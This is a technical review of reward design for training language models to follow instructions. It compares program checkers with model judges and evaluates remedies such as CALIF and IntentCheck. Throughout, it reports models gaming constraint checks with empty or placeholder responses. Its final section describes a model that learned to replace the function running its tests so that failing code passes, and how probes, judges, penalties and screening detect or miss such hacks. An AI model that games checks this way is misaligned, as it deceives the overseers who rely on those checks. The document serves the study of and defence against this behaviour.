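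If the original 100 trajectories all answer one prompt, GRPO gives each rewarded trajectory an advantage of +0.50 and each rejected one −2.00. The bad trajectories have an average advantage of −0.75, so the update still favours good ones, but the gap between the two averages is 1.25 instead of the 2.04 it would be with a perfect judge.

Random misses thus weaken the signal without reversing it. Systematic misses are worse: if the 20 missed failures all end with a false claim that the response meets every requirement, each gets +0.50 and the claim becomes more common. Once every bad trajectory contains the claim, the judge passes all 100 trajectories, so their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing more from the prompt.

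### Training with programs and with a model judge

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Diversity*, tested how much such errors matter using VerInstruct, a set of 22,000 instructions from the VerIF project. Programs can check the constraints in 22.3% of the instructions. The other 77.7% include constraints on properties such as tone, which Qwen3-32B judged. The team trained four models on the program-checked instructions only, on the judge-checked ones only, and on both. A response earned a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise.

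They evaluated the models on five benchmarks. Programs grade IFEval, IFBench and Multi-IF, which consists of three-turn conversations in eight languages. CFBench and FollowBench also include constraints that need a model judge. The table shows the average share of prompts on which a model met every constraint.

| Model | Untrained | Programs only | Judge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
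| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.7 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 |

Training with programs beat training with the judge on all four models, by 0.8 to 2.7 points, using less than a third as many instructions. Compared with mixed training, program-only training was ahead by about half a point on two models and behind by about a quarter of a point on the other two. These differences are ties, since the table has one score per model and no measure of variation between runs. They don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that program-only training consistently beats mixed training.

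On benchmarks that include judged constraints, program-only training did at least as well as judge-only training in seven of eight comparisons, even though it never rewarded the model for tone or style. Adding a judge to the programs can still help. Mixed training matched or beat program-only training on CFBench for every model, by up to three points. In VerIF's own ablation, which used training data from the same project, removing the judge lowered the CFBench score by 13 points.

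The comparison also changes both the instructions and the checker. Word limits might be better training material than requests about tone, even if a perfect judge checked both. Attributing the difference to judge errors requires measuring those errors.

### How many failures the judge misses

Zeng and colleagues had three experts label responses to 200 instructions, half from IFEval and half from CFBench, with a senior researcher settling serious disagreements. They then computed each checker's reward precision, which they describe as agreement with the human verdict, and its recall, which is the share of bad responses it catches.

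| Checker | Type of constraint | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Checkable by program | 96.0% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, all constraints at once | Checkable by program | 76.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, all constraints at once | Needs judgement | 74.5% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, one constraint at a time | Needs judgement | 83.5% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all constraints at once | Needs judgement | 86.3% | 63.8% |
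| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one constraint at a time | Needs judgement | 88.7% | 74.5% |

On constraints that both the program and the model judge can check, the program catches 81.2% of failures and the judge catches 30.6%, so the judge misses failures on precise requirements as well as vague ones. The judge also does worse as the number of constraints grows. Adding a second judged constraint to an instruction lowered its recall by 5.6 points.

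Recall matters more than precision in the worked example. If 40 of 100 trajectories are bad and the checker never rejects a good one, bad trajectories make up 35% of those rewarded when Qwen3-32B judges all constraints at once, 23% when it judges them one at a time, and 11% when the program checks them. The program is far better, but not the "near-perfect ground truth" the paper calls it. The sample is also small, and only the bad responses in it count towards recall.

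Zeng and colleagues argue that their models learned to exploit the judge. Their evidence is that the judge-only model earned rewards about 4% higher than the program-only model during training, yet scored about 2% lower on tests. But a judge that misses four out of five failures gives any model high rewards from the start, even one that hasn't learned to exploit it. Showing exploitation would require human labels from several points in training, because a judge's accuracy can change as the model changes.

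### Adding errors to a reliable checker

In a further experiment, Zeng and colleagues separated the effect of the checker from that of the constraints. They trained on instructions checked by a program but, with probability p, set the reward to 1 regardless of the program's result, so the checker missed a share p of the failures it would otherwise have caught.

Error rates (p) of up to 10% slightly improved the IFEval score. Above that, performance declined overall. The researchers also estimated the value of p that would match the model judge's recall. At matched error rates, program-only, judge-only and mixed training gave almost identical IFEval scores, within half a point at p = 50%. This is the paper's best evidence that missed failures, rather than the type of constraint, explain the judge's disadvantage.

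The evidence is limited to IFEval. For CFBench, the paper states that program-only training clearly outperformed the alternatives, but then concludes that it failed to generalise when the reward was noisy. These claims are hard to reconcile. The artificial errors are also random, whereas a real judge tends to miss the same kinds of failure repeatedly, and a model can learn to produce those failures.

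The researchers also varied the number of constraints per instruction and found an early gain followed by a slight decline. They take this as evidence that diversity matters less than precision. However, an instruction with six constraints isn't necessarily more varied than one with two, so the experiment is weak evidence about the benefit of covering more types of constraint.

### The 13.4% gain and the 58% saving

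Zeng and colleagues then changed the mixed training data in two ways. They removed every instruction on which the model never earned a reward during a short pilot run (five epochs, for example), and they limited each remaining instruction to at most one constraint checked by a model judge. The paper's best models were therefore still trained with a model judge as well as programs.

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score from 51.6 to 64.8, or 13.2 points. The abstract reports a 13.4% improvement over "competitive baselines", although the comparison is with the untrained model. The gain over ordinary mixed training was 7.5 points. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 8.6 points over its untrained version and 5.5 over mixed training. The 7B model's maths score on GSM8K hardly changed, while its general knowledge score on MMLU fell by 1.4 points.

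In an ablation on the 7B model, removing the unrewarded instructions raised the average to 62.7, which is 5.5 points above mixed training, and limiting judged constraints added another 2.1. The larger gain from removing instructions fits poorly with the paper's diagnosis. The pilot can filter out instructions that are too hard or whose checker rejects everything, but it keeps those on which the judge wrongly rewards failures, because they do earn rewards. Only the limit on judged constraints directly targets these missed failures. The filter may instead help because instructions that never earn a reward produce no update, so removing them leaves more useful ones in each batch.

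On the 32B model, the new method cut the time per training step by 58%, from 19.63 minutes with ordinary mixed training to 8.23 minutes, mainly because the judge had fewer constraints to assess. These times don't include the pilot.

### The attention-based explanation

To investigate why training on word counts would help with requests about tone, Zeng and colleagues examined the models' attention weights, which determine how strongly a model draws on each part of the prompt as it writes. Relative to the untrained model, program-only training increased average attention to the request by 0.38 on IFEval and reduced attention to the constraints by 0.46. Judge-only training reduced attention to the request by 0.40 and increased attention to the constraints by 0.36. The changes on CFBench were similar.

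The researchers conclude that the program-trained model has internalised a general skill of following instructions, so it no longer needs to attend as much to the constraints. This is possible, but the measurements don't establish it. More attention to the constraints in the better model could just as naturally have been taken as a sign of improvement. The researchers also didn't alter the attention weights to see whether instruction following changed. They acknowledge that attention is only a qualitative proxy and that they have no definitive measure of the skill.

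An easy test would use the runs with artificial errors. If accurate rewards cause the shift in attention, the shift should shrink steadily as p increases. The benchmark results would stand even if this explanation were wrong.

### A judge trained on human verdicts

If missed failures are the problem, a better judge should help. Meta's RIFL, a training method that He and colleagues published with AdvancedIF, replaces an off-the-shelf judge with a trained one. Human experts decided whether model responses met each criterion in a rubric and explained why. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on about 5,000 of these examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, rewarding it for the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'.

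The judge's F1 score against human labels rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after fine-tuning and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning, about the same as o3-mini's. A score of 0.728 still implies many errors, and F1 doesn't show how many of them are failures the judge missed.

He and colleagues illustrate the effect with a request for a dragon-themed birthday party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The model trained with the original judge wrote an invitation, discussed its exclamation marks and then produced one "final" rewrite after another. With the trained judge, the model wrote a single clean invitation, but it contains ten exclamation marks, an error a one-line program would have caught.

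The reward also included the two extra criteria that require a clean and complete response. In another published example, a model trained without these criteria followed each joke it wrote for a kindergarten class with a note that the joke met the requirements. Both criteria depend on the judge recognising attempts to mislead it, so they fail when the judge misses one.

The model trained with RIFL gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF and 2.9 on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, with OpenAI's o3-mini grading both. On IFEval, which uses programs to grade responses, its score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0. The model had little room to improve on IFEval, so this isn't strong evidence against RIFL. Still, every substantial gain depends on o3-mini's verdicts. The training judge also used the same prompt as AdvancedIF's evaluation judge, so the model may have partly learned what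 judges given that prompt tend to accept. There is no benchmark score for a model trained with the original judge, so it is unknown how much the better judge contributed.

When the judge makes mistakes, RIFL's all-or-nothing reward makes a response with several violations less likely to pass, but a good response more likely to be rejected. Suppose a judge independently misses half of all violations. A response with two violations then has a 25% chance of passing. But if the judge also wrongly fails 5% of satisfied criteria, a perfect response to an eight-criterion rubric has a 34% chance of being rejected. The all-or-nothing reward did best in testing, with an AdvancedIF average of 58.1, against 53.6 for a reward equal to the fraction of criteria met. He and colleagues report 55.7 for an equal mix of the two, but the three category scores they give for it average 52.8.

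### Adding programs to model judges

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine both kinds of checker and test what each adds. Before training, GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model writes programs for any constraints that code can check. During training, the reward uses three scores between 0 and 1:

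- The rubric score, s_r, is the weighted average of separate verdicts on each criterion, with half credit for partial success.
- The global score, s_g, is a model judge's overall rating.
- The code score, s_c, is the share of programs that the response passes.

If the prompt has constraints that code can check, the reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

where α sets the weight of the overall rating and declines during training. Without such constraints, the code score drops out and the divisor becomes 1 + α.

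Averaging limits the effect of any one mistake. With α = 1, wrongly passing one of ten equally weighted criteria raises the reward by only 0.033, whereas under an all-or-nothing rule it could raise the reward from 0 to 1. The drawback is that a response can't be rejected just for failing a program's check. A response that breaks its only checkable constraint but scores 1 on the rubric and 0.9 overall still gets a reward of 0.63.

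In the ablation, Weng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Qwen7B with different rewards while keeping the prompts, training settings and budget the same. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was the judge. They also tested Skywork, an existing reward model trained on preferences between responses.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
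| Skywork | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, overall rating and programs | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

Training with model judges alone produced most of the improvement, including 8.6 points on IFEval. This is strong evidence that training with a fallible judge can still improve instruction following, because IFEval and IFBench are both graded by programs, which don't have the judge's biases. Adding programs to the judges raised IFEval by a further 3.5 points and IFBench by 2.0, but WritingBench by only 0.9, which is consistent with programs mainly correcting errors on checkable constraints.

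Skywork improved writing more than the rubric did but slightly lowered the IFEval score. A judge of general quality may therefore be of little use for teaching a model to follow constraints, even when its ratings improve the model in other ways.

The published spread in IFEval scores is 0.3 points for each of the last two rewards, much smaller than the difference between their scores. But the spread seems to come from repeated evaluations, so it may not capture the variation between training runs. The ablation also has no run with programs alone, so it doesn't show whether programs would have done as well without a judge, as they nearly did in *Precision over Diversity*.

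### Verdicts on whole rule sets and single rules

Weng and colleagues ask their judge about one criterion at a time, whereas RIFL's judge receives the whole rubric in one prompt. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) show that this choice can change the verdict. They gave six judge models 500 scenarios and a simplified set of 57 rules from OpenAI's published specification for model behaviour. Each judge checked responses against the whole set in one call and against each rule in a separate call. If a judge finds that a response breaks any rule, it should also find that the response breaks the set.

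Judging rules separately and judging them together gave conflicting verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Judges were almost always more lenient when they saw the whole set. In one scenario, a model's response called melatonin generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against regulated advice, but none when it saw the full set.

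Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. When judges answered this way, their overall verdict almost always matched their verdicts on the individual rules, which suggests that the presence of other rules changes how a judge reads each rule.

Training the judge with GRPO helped more. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the whole set of rules agreed with the original model's separate verdicts on each rule. On new scenarios, the rate of conflict fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained judge changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of those on single rules, so it didn't become more consistent by being lenient everywhere.

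A more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose a judge checks each rule separately and wrongly reports a violation in 2% of checks. If the errors are independent, checking 57 rules would produce at least one false report for 68% of acceptable responses. The more lenient verdict from judging all the rules together might then be the right one. Liao and colleagues had no human labels to show which verdicts were right, and they didn't train a model with the more consistent judge.

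*Precision over Diversity* found, using human labels, that judging each constraint separately raised Qwen3-32B's recall on judged constraints from 20.9% to 54.7% and also increased its precision. Those instructions had far fewer constraints than a long rule set, for which a developer would need to check that a similar gain in recall didn't come with many more false positives.

### When to use programs, judges or both

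The case for programs is strongest when code can test a constraint exactly. Programs caught far more failures than a model judge on the same constraints, and adding them to judges improved scores in the controlled ablation. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) also found that removing its rule-based reward lowered every listed score, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Using programs alone is reasonable when they can check most of the important constraints, or when the only affordable judge misses most failures. However, even a program that makes no errors can reward a response that passes every check but ignores the request.

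Requirements such as tone or consistency with an earlier turn need a model judge. The controlled ablation supports using a judge despite its errors, as long as it assesses specific criteria and not just general quality. Before training, developers can estimate the judge's recall from human labels on responses from the model they plan to train, then use the formula above to calculate how many rewards would go to failing responses.

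Most real instructions mix requirements that a program can check with ones that need a judge. The evidence favours using programs wherever they apply and a judge for the rest, with either few judged constraints per prompt or a separate verdict on each. It is less clear how much to spend on a better judge, because none of these studies reports benchmark scores for models trained on the same judged constraints with a weak judge and a strong one. RIFL had both judges available but published only a sample response from each run.

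## Responses that satisfy the checks but do not answer the request

Constraint checks don't measure whether a response answers the request, so a model can earn the full reward for a useless response. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. A normal recipe repeats many words, so the requirements conflict, and models trained on constraint rewards tend to prioritise the constraint over the request.

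Training a model to satisfy checks may make its responses worse in other ways. Training that raised a Tülu 3 model's IFBench score by 19 points also lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3. AlpacaEval 2 uses a model judge to compare whole responses. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so these scores don't show whether the responses that met the constraints were also the ones that got worse.

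### Two scores for the same response

Yoon and colleagues gave frontier models the prompts from IFBench, which adds constraints to real users' requests, and computed two scores from the same responses. Constraint satisfaction is the share of prompts on which IFBench's programs accept the response. Response quality is a rating from 1 to 10 for how well the response answers the request, averaged over three model judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges' criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity.

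Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. Yoon and colleagues also gave models the requests without the constraints, to find out whether these models were simply worse at answering. Every model tested this way scored high on quality. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, most of all for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a question with a full explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied with only "No." and the digits 0 to 4. The program gave this reply full marks, but the judges rated it 2.00. The model could easily have met the constraint with an explanation that contained five numbers.

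Other constraints make a good answer harder to write, as the tiramisu example shows, so some of the drop in quality is unavoidable. The two scores also aren't completely separate, because the judges' instructions mention conformity to constraints. Still, the comparison with unconstrained requests shows that models can score high on IFBench while giving poor answers, even when they are able to give good ones. This also affects public rankings, because Ai2, the institute behind IFBench, reports that Artificial Analysis added the benchmark to its Intelligence Index, a combined score for a model's overall capability.

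### What training on constraint scores does to answers

The frontier models differ in many ways besides their training on constraints. Yoon and colleagues therefore ran controlled experiments with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and with Tülu 3 8B. They trained these five configurations on about 95,000 prompts, rewarding each response by the share of constraints it met. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0 to 44.9, while average response quality, now rated by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

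On prompts where the trained model met constraints that the original model had failed, quality fell by 2.05 points on average. Some of that drop may be unavoidable when meeting a difficult constraint. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where both models passed. The original model had already met those constraints with better answers on average, so this second drop is the clearest evidence that the training itself damaged the answers.

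Constraints on individual words, which the original models handled worst, showed the largest gain in constraint satisfaction and the largest loss of quality. Responses also became much shorter, and a shorter response has fewer words that could break such a constraint.

### How CALIF changes the reward

Yoon and colleagues propose a correction called CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following. It starts from Bayes' rule. If x is the request, c the constraints and y the response, then

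$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x, y) \times p(y \mid x)$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the factor left out is the same for every response. A good response therefore needs both a high probability of meeting the constraints (the first term on the right) and a high probability as an answer to the request alone (the second). A reward for constraints covers only the first term, so "No. 0 1 2 3 4" scores well even though it would be a very improbable answer to the original question.

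CALIF estimates the second term with a frozen copy of the original model, which many training programs already keep for the KL penalty. For a response of |y| tokens, the copy computes the average log-likelihood

$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A value of −1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% per token, and −5.9 to about 0.3%.

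1. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone.
2. The frozen copy scores both as answers to the request alone. The first score, ℓ₀, becomes the lower limit for that prompt, and the second, ℓ₁, becomes the upper limit.
3. During training, the copy scores each new response in the same way. If the model reasons first, only the final answer counts.
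4. The training program compares this score, ℓ, with the two limits and sets the reward.

If v is the share of constraints met, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \leq \ell \leq \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A response below the lower limit, ℓ₀, looks less like an answer to the request than the original model's constrained response did. It keeps its reward for constraints, v, but gets no bonus. A response between the limits gets the bonus if it meets at least one constraint. If sampling puts ℓ₀ above the upper limit, ℓ₁, no response to that prompt gets a bonus, and the reward is v up to ℓ₁ and zero above it.

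The upper limit rejects responses that are more predictable than the original model's natural answer. Without it, a model could raise a response's likelihood by repeating itself, because each repetition is easy to predict from the one before. When Yoon and colleagues tested a reward that simply grew with likelihood, Qwen3-1.7B's average response lengthened from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% to 18%.

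The table shows how each version of the reward changed that model on IFBench.

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average log-likelihood | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
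| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Constraints plus likelihood, no limits | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

Removing the lower limit brings back the short, empty responses, and removing the upper limit makes responses longer and worse. Both limits are therefore necessary, at least for this model.

The upper limit may also reject good answers. If a constraint barely affects the wording, new responses early in training resemble the original model's answer to the request alone. About half of them would then exceed ℓ₁ by chance and earn nothing, even if they met every constraint. Yoon and colleagues tested limits based on eight samples instead of one, and the results changed little. This reduces the concern about noisy limits, but it doesn't show how many good answers the rule rejects.

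### How much of the gain remains

Across the five configurations, Yoon and colleagues report average constraint satisfaction of 34.6 with CALIF and average response quality of 4.59, slightly above the original 4.51. CALIF keeps about 43% of the constraint gain that the simpler reward produced. The other 57% was not necessarily a false gain, since some of those responses may have answered the request well, and CALIF may also make constraints slower to learn.

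On prompts that went from failing to passing, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF, compared with 2.05 without it. But fewer prompts went from failing to passing with CALIF, so the two figures cover different prompts, and those that passed with CALIF may have been easier. This objection applies less to prompts that the original model already passed, where quality rose by 0.01 points with CALIF and fell by 1.26 without it.

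A stronger KL penalty, which holds the model closer to its starting point, didn't achieve the same result because it prevented most of the learning. At the setting where Qwen3-1.7B kept its original quality of 3.98, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2 to 23.0.

On AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which also test requirements that programs can't check, CALIF improved on the original model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the constraint-only reward did so in 14. The table shows the share of AdvancedIF's complex single-turn requests on which each of three models met every criterion.

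| Model | Original | Constraints only | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 18.1% | 12.4% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 41.1% | 44.6% | 46.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 27.7% | 28.4% | 32.9% |

Rewarding constraints alone made the smallest model worse on this benchmark but helped the 4B model when it reasoned before answering. Model judges grade these benchmarks, and their mistakes affect the scores. However, CALIF uses no judge during training, so the model could not learn to satisfy one. The published margins of error come from repeated evaluations of the same trained models and don't cover differences between training runs.

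### IFDecorator's gate and trap instructions

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by adding a model judge to the reward. It describes a prompt that asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and gives `<<title>>` as an example of the format. A program that checks only for the brackets accepts a response that copies the example.

Their gate, IntentCheck, asks a judge whether the response does what the user wanted, apart from the surface constraints. The judge looks for missing components, contradictions, failure to resolve the question and safety problems, and a single fault means rejection. The reward is

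$$R = V_{\text{intent}} \times V_{\text{rules}} \times V_{\text{criteria}}$$

where each term is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The second term requires every rule-based check to pass, and the third requires a model judge to accept every softer criterion, such as style. A response that ignores the request gets zero, however many constraints it meets.

To measure shortcuts separately, Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions that tempt a model to satisfy a program without doing the task. Predefined patterns detect four kinds of shortcut:

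- copying a placeholder instead of filling it in
- writing list entries with no content
- reaching a required count by repeating a letter or word
- copying section markers instead of writing the sections

The shortcut rate is the share of trap instructions for which the response matches at least one pattern. The reward doesn't use these matches, so training doesn't directly teach the model to avoid detection. If the reward used them, the model could learn shortcuts that the patterns don't cover, and the rate would fall without a real improvement.

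The most informative comparison uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the judge. Its IFEval scores are the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint under strict scoring, and the shortcut rates come from a chart by Guo and colleagues.

| Version | IFEval | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.6% | 25.6% |
| Trained without IntentCheck | 90.0% | 27.6% |
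| Trained with IntentCheck | 83.7% | 5.5% |

Adding IntentCheck reduces the IFEval gain from 17.4 to 11.1 points, so someone who saw only the IFEval scores would choose the version without it, even though that version takes shortcuts five times as often. As with CALIF, the difference in gains isn't a direct count of false successes, because a strict judge also rejects some good responses.

The shortcut rate after training without IntentCheck is only two points higher than before training, so this comparison is better evidence that IntentCheck removes shortcuts than that training without it creates them. Stronger evidence that such training creates shortcuts comes from a run with rule-based checks alone, in which the rate peaked at 65.7%. In one published response from training without IntentCheck, the model was asked to classify a restaurant review as positive or negative and put some words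 in italics. It wrote "italic text" in italics and never classified the review.

According to the paper's introduction, IntentCheck reduced the shortcut rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. Those figures match the 32-billion-parameter model's rates before and after all of the training, which also used a new set of instructions selected for difficulty, so they don't isolate IntentCheck's effect. The same model's IFEval score rose from 79.5% to 87.4%.

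Two other benchmarks suggest that the full method improved answers as well as constraint scores. On WildBench, which covers realistic requests, the 7B model's score rose from 18.3 to 30.7. On FollowBench, the share of instructions on which it met every constraint rose from 52.0% to 56.1%, but its score on constraints about content fell from 57.6% to 48.8%.

### Comparing the two remedies

The two methods give very different signals for an empty response that meets the constraints. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a prompt with one constraint, CALIF's likelihood scores place each response correctly, and IntentCheck's judge makes no mistakes. GRPO then gives these advantages.

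| Response | Attempts | Constraints only | CALIF | IntentCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, meets the constraint | 2 | +0.77 | +1.09 | +1.73 |
| Empty, meets the constraint | 2 | +0.77 | +0.90 | −0.58 |
| Repetitive, meets the constraint | 1 | +0.77 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Good answer, breaks the constraint | 3 | −1.29 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

IntentCheck discourages the empty responses, but CALIF still reinforces them, though less than good answers, when any attempt fails the constraint. With a bonus of 0.1 and eight attempts, a single failure keeps the average reward below 1, so an empty response that earns 1 gets a positive advantage. Empty responses get a negative advantage only when all eight attempts meet the constraint. For example, if five of the eight are empty and three are good, the advantage is −0.77 for the empty responses and +1.29 for the good ones.

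Yoon and colleagues tried bonuses from 0.001 to 1, and all of them preserved quality while improving constraint satisfaction. The size of the bonus may have mattered so little because, in a group where every attempt meets the constraints, dividing by the standard deviation gives even a tiny bonus its full effect.

IntentCheck can detect when a fluent response answers the wrong question or contradicts itself. CALIF can't do this reliably because its frozen copy measures only how probable the text is, and a confidently worded false statement can be quite probable. CALIF also relies on the original model answering the request well, and if it doesn't, the limits preserve a poor standard.

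IntentCheck requires a judge to read every response during training, and the judge's quality matters. When Guo and colleagues replaced the 32B judge with a 7B one, the trained 7B model scored 81.9% on IFEval, not far below the original 83.7%. But its average over 12 general benchmarks fell from 67.0 before training to 64.7, whereas with the larger judge it rose slightly to 67.2. CALIF needs no extra model and makes at most one additional pass of the frozen copy over each response.

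No published experiment compares the two methods directly. Yoon and colleagues tested a reward that used a judge, but it gave a bonus of 0.1 to responses rated above a threshold and still rewarded empty responses for meeting constraints. CALIF beat this reward, with both a weak judge and a stronger one, on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 8B and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. The stronger judge produced higher response quality for both models, as expected, since training and evaluation used the same rating instructions. We can infer little from these results about a strict gate such as IntentCheck.

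CALIF is more practical when the original model answers well and a good judge is too expensive. A gate is better suited to tasks where a fluent response may still fail the user, provided the developer has checked the judge against human verdicts.

### What a claim of better instruction following must report

A higher constraint score shows better instruction following only if the same responses also answer the requests. The most direct measure is the share of responses that both meet the constraints and answer the request. Separate averages are less informative because the responses that meet the constraints may be the ones that answer badly. If a model judges the answers, it should be one that was not used in training, and people should check a sample of its ratings.

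Like any training rule, the claim also needs to be tested against a run without the proposed remedy. Guo and colleagues' comparison shows why, because the run with the best IFEval score had the worst shortcut rate. A test for shortcuts should stay outside the reward, and its patterns need checking because they may flag a legitimate placeholder or miss a new shortcut. Average response length is another warning sign and is easy to measure. For Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 485 to 152 tokens as quality declined.

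Several of the gains from other training methods do not fully meet this standard. Zeng and colleagues found an advantage for training with programs, but they measured it partly on benchmarks that check only constraints. Their results on CFBench and FollowBench make it less likely that shortcuts explain all of the advantage. PARIF's gate and RIFL's completeness criterion provide more protection during training, but both rely on a judge to recognise an evasive answer.

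## Penalising flagged trajectories compared with discarding them

IntentCheck lowers the reward of a response that its judge flags. A developer could discard the response instead. This avoids penalising the model for the judge's false positives, but does not train the model to avoid the behaviour. Two studies of reward hacking in Qwen3-4B compare these options on the same task and repeat each run with several random seeds.

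### Penalties and screening with perfect and imperfect labels

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained a model on 992 programming problems. A correct solution earned a reward of 3.0 and properly formatted code earned 0.5. A loophole in the environment let a response replace the function that runs the tests by defining its own version. The researchers counted a response as a hack if it passed its own tests but failed the real ones.

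Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. After 200 steps with no intervention, it hacked in 79%. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

Because the researchers could run the real tests on every response, they could label hacks perfectly. In one set of three runs they subtracted 3.0 from the reward of each hack, and in another they screened the hacks out. Penalties reduced hacking to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both sets of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, a surprising result that the researchers explain only tentatively.

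Developers rarely have perfect labels, so the study also tested labels with random errors, a model judge and a probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. With the probe, the model learned to hack in none of the three penalty runs and one of the three screening runs. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right about only half of the responses during training, though it flagged 85% to 95% of the hacks. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection, but the model learned to hack in two of the three runs that used the judge for screening. Across all detectors, the final hacking rate was above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

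Screening out flagged solutions harmed learning less than penalising them. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3 points). This is probably because penalising a wrongly flagged solution makes the model less likely to write sound code, whereas screening only removes the example.

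False positives still cause problems under screening. In one run, the probe eventually flagged more than half of all responses, leaving much less data in each update. Correct solutions were rare, so the few hacks that the probe missed had a large influence and hacking spread quickly.

### Why perfect screening can fail

In their larger study, Wong and colleagues trained ten seeds per condition for 400 steps. With perfect screening, hacks came to outnumber correct solutions in four of the ten runs. This is compatible with the earlier result of 0.9%. If each run has a 40% chance of failing in this way, three runs will all succeed about 22% of the time, and the earlier runs were only half as long.

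Screening removed every hack in these runs. But the study doesn't count a response as a hack if it replaces the tests and also solves the problem, so such responses stayed in the data and earned the full reward. Failed attempts to hack also stayed in. Wong and colleagues conclude that, without a penalty, the model doesn't learn that the hack itself is the unwanted behaviour.

A small example shows how screening can even encourage the habit. Suppose a group contains two responses of each of these kinds:

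- correct, with the real tests left alone
- correct, but with the tests replaced
- wrong, with the tests replaced so that they pass (a hack)
- wrong, with the real tests left alone

Screening removes the two hacks. The two remaining responses that replace the tests are correct, and their average advantage is +0.71. The four that leave the tests alone include two failures, so their average is −0.35. The update therefore favours replacing the tests, because screening has removed the responses that did so and gave a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3.0 and no screening, both averages would be zero. As the model replaces the tests more often, it also does so on problems it can't solve, and those responses are hacks.

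A broader label would help, such as one that flags any response that replaces the tests. A detector with more false positives can have a similar effect if it also flags these related responses. In *Steering RL Training*, penalties based on a probe eliminated hacking, even though the probe was only 80% accurate during training. Labels that were 90% accurate, with random errors, left an average hacking rate of 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected precursors of hacking as well as hacks.

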